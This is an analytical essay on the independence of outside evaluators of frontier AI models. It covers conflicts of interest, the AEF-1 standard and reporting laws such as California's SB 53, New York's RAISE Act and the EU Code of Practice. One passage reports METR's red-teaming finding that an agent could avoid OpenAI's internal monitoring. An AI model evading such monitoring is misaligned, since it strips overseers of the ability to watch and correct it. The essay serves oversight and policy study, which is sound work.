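For example, suppose that a future invitation is worth 10 to an evaluator (V) and that being caught softening a report would lose it 30 on the same scale (R). If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of an invitation from 90% to 50%, softening the report has an expected gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the evaluator benefits from softening. If shared logs and replications raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss rises to 6, which is more than the gain.

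Few evaluators would deliberately do this calculation. The pressure is more likely to affect choices that are hard to call wrong, such as whether to spend another week on elicitation or how to count an ambiguous success. In the invented test, a slightly smaller token budget could lower the 22% to 19%, and the evaluator could defend that budget as reasonable.

The developer's choice of evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator honestly reports what it finds. Suppose ten evaluators look for the same serious fault. Five are thorough and find it 90% of the time, and the other five find it 50% of the time. If the developer drops everyone who reported the fault, it keeps on average 0.5 of the thorough evaluators and 2.5 of the others. The thorough evaluators have gone from half of the group to a sixth.

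There is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't drop evaluators for publishing critical findings. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described several ways an agent could avoid the company's monitoring, and reported that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. OpenAI announced METR's new pilot less than four weeks later, with a further test of its monitors to come. But METR is so well known that dropping it would have attracted attention, especially after the September pledge, and a smaller evaluator has less of this protection.

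Declining payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, which still depends on the developer for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI had to approve each member of the embedded team beforehand, and it decides on any request for more access during the six-week pilot. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

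Financial auditing has the same basic conflict, because the company under audit pays the auditor. US law therefore takes several decisions away from the managers whose accounts are under review. A listed company must have an audit, so it can't avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor. A committee of its board hires the auditor and sets the fee, and the partner in charge has to rotate off after five years. A company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose any recent disagreements between them, and the auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's description. Transluce's direct line to a board committee resembles the rule that a board committee hires the auditor. The pilots' published terms include no counterpart to the rule on disclosing disagreements, so a developer could decline to renew an evaluator's contract without publicly explaining why.

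### Conflicts that AEF-1 misses

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critical essays on the AI Evaluator Forum, thinks the problem goes beyond individual contracts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a circle of money and staff in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to create evaluation organisations, and people move between all three. He writes that many of the Forum's twelve members grew out of funding associated with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given heavily to work on AI risk. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme of a charity in this network. One of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce.

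After this first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. His second essay examines it clause by clause and finds it full of gaps. Bak-Coleman compares it with the rules of medical and scientific journals:

| Gap in AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | His example | Rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It asks about simultaneous employment, not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers | An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before submission |
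| It bars control by the tested developer, but not by a competitor | Goodfire assesses OpenAI after taking investment from Anthropic | US heart associations let panel members with ties to a competitor discuss a recommendation, but not vote on it |
| It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues | An invented evaluator whose sister holds shares in the tested company | |
| It can't deal with the hope of future access | The same evaluator fears that he won't be invited back | |
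| Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | The same evaluator's funder is asked to invest in the company | |

The job talks did take place, and readers know about them because METR disclosed them even though the checklist didn't require it. Bak-Coleman is therefore right about the wording, but the example hardly supports a suspicion of concealment. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which is broader than its specific questions. Still, METR didn't explain how much difference the talks made, and readers had little way to judge for themselves because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. The professional code for US accountants goes beyond disclosure by requiring an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to stop working on that client's audit.

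Two of his other examples concern recent work for a developer. By his account, one co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the recent job. A rule like *PNAS*'s would require both to declare such ties if they fell within the four years. A reader who relied on the checklist alone would have missed relevant information, though neither example shows that anyone changed a finding.

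A strict ban on former employees would exclude people who know, for example, where OpenAI's logs are and which tests its staff distrust. Few people have that knowledge without having worked for a developer. A sensible compromise, which the heart associations use, is to let a former employee help find the evidence while colleagues without recent ties decide what the report concludes. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which AEF-1's employment question covers in little detail.

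Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over the company. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that could become its client's subsidiary has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the client. However, turning down such an offer is fairly strong evidence that Goodfire's owners don't put money first.

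Bak-Coleman's argument about donors is harder to assess because the direction of the bias is unclear. An investor in an AI company gains if evaluators declare its models safe. But a donor who gives because AI might cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger, and here the same person can be both. He anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that trust depends on the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and asks how the public would see an oil-industry watchdog funded this way. METR's own conflicts policy uses a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details.

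Shared donors and staff also make the evaluators less independent of each other. OpenAI chose four organisations with different methods, which should help them catch each other's mistakes. But if several of them hire from the same small circle and depend on the same funders, they may overlook the same things, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated teams.

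## What obliges a company to report results truthfully and act on them?

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is about a voluntary agreement, so Apollo can do little except tell the public what it was not allowed to see. A law can impose duties that a developer can't negotiate away. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws, but most of the duties concern the document a company publishes, and few cover the test runs it is based on.

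### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews test results before deciding to release a model.

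When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The act encourages more detail but doesn't require it. For the invented hacking test, one sentence saying the model scored 19.5%, below the company's threshold, might be enough. The company could leave out the number of runs, the token budget and the twelve attempts that reached the time limit.

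SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer would probably break this rule if it ran the test ten times and published only the lowest score, but probably not if it published 19.5% because of a bug it had not noticed. No clause explicitly requires the developer to correct the score once it finds the bug, although it could hardly repeat the score in good faith after that.

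A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The required summaries limit this effect because companies can't leave out their results entirely. But staff may well say less in interviews and blog posts, and cautious lawyers will prefer shorter summaries.

The act regulates the underlying evaluation runs mainly by holding the company to its own promises. If a company's framework commits it to keeping every transcript, the state can penalise it for deleting them. But the company chooses what the framework promises and can change it later. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a developer could apparently raise its limit from 20% to 25%, release the model, and explain the change several weeks later.

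Only the state's Attorney General can sue for violations of these reporting rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which assessed that August's version of the bill, lists duties for auditors and a requirement to keep audit reports for five years, neither of which is in the final act.

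Nobody outside the company automatically gets the raw evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally, normally every three months. The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't require it to keep the transcripts on which that information was based.

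### What SB 53 protects employees for saying

Since regulators see only summaries, they may depend on employees to learn about a hidden run. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knows that the company hid nine of its ten runs would probably qualify, but one who only finds a grader setting suspicious might not.

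This part of the act protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. An OpenAI employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR about a hidden run would therefore not be protected by it, though other laws might help. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and usually share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

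If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the late amendments removed contractors from this strong protection. Contractors do much of the rating and testing of models, including on the platforms where Anthropic's filters were off.

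### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a company must describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds and assessments, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the release report again consists of summaries, including results and the involvement of third-party evaluators. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

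New York's original version required more record-keeping. Developers had to keep their unredacted safety protocol and testing records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years, according to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. CounselStack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* still has the old wording for the protocol. But in March 2026 the governor signed an amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, that repealed and replaced the whole article. In the new text, the record-keeping duties that Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes are tied to redactions, as in California. Companies that rely on guides to the 2025 version may therefore misunderstand what the law now requires.

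Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires large developers to file a registration statement with a new state office. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns at least 5%, which could help officials spot an evaluator whose donor has a large stake in the company it tests. The office can charge $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information in the statement, but this penalty doesn't cover safety results. Developers pay the office's running costs in shares set by the state.

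Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures over the year, but an annual audit will often come too late to affect a particular model's release, since developers now put out several a year. An auditor who checks only procedures could also approve the invented test with its faulty time limit.

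### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's rules come closest to regulating the evaluation runs themselves. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

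A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a model report, most of which the public doesn't see. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explains how the company ran the tests, scored them, and drew out the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

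Five samples will probably miss a rare fault. In the hypothetical test, where 12 of 200 attempts reached the time limit, five random transcripts would include at least one of those 12 about 27% of the time, and one of the four or so attempts that would have succeeded only about 10% of the time. The right to request more samples is therefore more useful, provided that someone in the AI Office notices the 12 interrupted attempts and asks for them. The company also draws the samples itself, so the office has to trust that it chose them at random.

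The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and test a model itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the limit would be $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

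### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but on September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies set up internal controls to monitor their models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and a board committee receives reports from both.

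The accord creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. They also quote the accord's statement that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the first deadline is December 31, by which each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting. Auditors will therefore start before there are agreed standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

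Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise by hiring experts to examine its models for months, and another could keep the same promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls and giving it a narrow task. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. That is a reason to be cautious about Desai's remedy, which includes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, but the accord does leave these questions open.

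The accord is also about controls rather than scores, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company runs a hacking test before every release without checking whether the model really solved 39 tasks.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, provides the most systematic evidence so far on whether outside findings change anything. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

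Of the 211 adverse findings in the study, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a response only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. They also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one involved binding action.

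The 86% may include serious findings that companies acted on without saying so. A developer might fix a weakness quietly because an announcement would help attackers or embarrass the company, or it might have already found the weakness itself and see no reason to credit an outsider. Even if companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of all 179, would still have had no response. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, which is a problem because a customer or regulator who reads about a serious flaw usually can't find out whether it still exists.

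Companies can document their responses when they choose to, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. In US transport, for example, the Department of Transportation must answer the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any it refuses.

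A rule like this would suit AI findings better than a duty to obey every evaluator, because evaluators make mistakes too. If an evaluator's harness had a bug, the company could show this in its answer, and everyone could learn from the mistake.

### Who checks the evaluators?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to carry out SB 53. It describes the act as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Under the act's text, officials mostly receive summaries, so the act relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

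The report also shows how small this field is. One contributor has since moved to the California office that receives the companies' reports, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Carnegie lists all three moves, so readers can take them into account.

In a more ambitious proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) asks Congress to create a federal body that would accredit and oversee auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them. Auditors then wouldn't depend on the companies they audit for their next job, and companies couldn't drop auditors who find faults.

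The earlier example of ten evaluators gives an estimate of the benefit of neutral assignment. Five of them find a serious fault 90% of the time, and the other five find one 50% of the time. After a developer has dropped everyone who reported the first fault, an evaluator picked at random from the rest has on average about a 57% chance of finding another one like it. With random assignment from all ten, the chance remains 70%. But the fees are voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory, as New York has done with the charges for its new office.

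The EU's AI Office is working on a scoring system instead. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their managerial, financial and operational independence from the developer. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. Accreditation is usually pass or fail, whereas a score can distinguish an evaluator that accepts free computing time from one that gets most of its income from the developer.

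### Cost, capacity and security

Desai warns that an expensive audit process could shut out smaller developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this by reserving their main duties for large companies. Qualified evaluators are harder to find than the money to pay them. If the AI Office sets its independence criteria so high that few evaluators pass, more companies will be able to use the Code's exception for those that can't find a qualified evaluator, and fewer outside evaluations could result.

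Even qualified auditors may lack good methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical problem, because it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that badly designed rules could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A similarly narrow safety audit could give a developer a certificate to show courts or customers without making its results more reliable.

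Security is the best argument against letting many people see the raw evidence, because intruders could steal logs of hacking tests from any organisation that holds them. California exempted incident reports and companies' internal-use assessments from its public records law for this kind of reason. A developer can still keep the logs without sharing them widely, by storing them on its own systems and showing them to an inspector there.

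### Which duties reach the runs?

The invented test shows how differently the two most detailed sets of rules treat the same fault:

| Fault | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, one published | Probably a misleading statement, if anyone finds out | All relevant results belong in the model report |
| Time limit too short, unnoticed | Probably no violation | Sample transcripts might reveal it |
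| Model changed after the test | New report only after a "substantial" change, which the company's own framework defines | Updated report if the change undermines the case for release |
| Transcripts deleted | No general duty to keep them | The company could not supply further samples on request |
| Finding ignored | Penalty only if the company breaks its own framework | The company has to justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable |

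None of these rules requires a complete register of runs, a hash of the tested snapshot or a log that reveals tampering. California's ban on misleading statements does cover a deliberately falsified run, because the published score would be false. But the Attorney General would have to prove the falsification, and the company may have legally deleted the transcripts by the time an employee comes forward.

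California and New York could close much of this gap by extending the rule they already have for redacted text. If developers had to keep the raw log and manifest of every run behind a published safety result for five years, investigators could follow up a tip, rerun the grader and count the runs. Storing a log like the one from the invented test would cost almost nothing, and the company would not have to show it to anyone until an investigator had a reason to ask.
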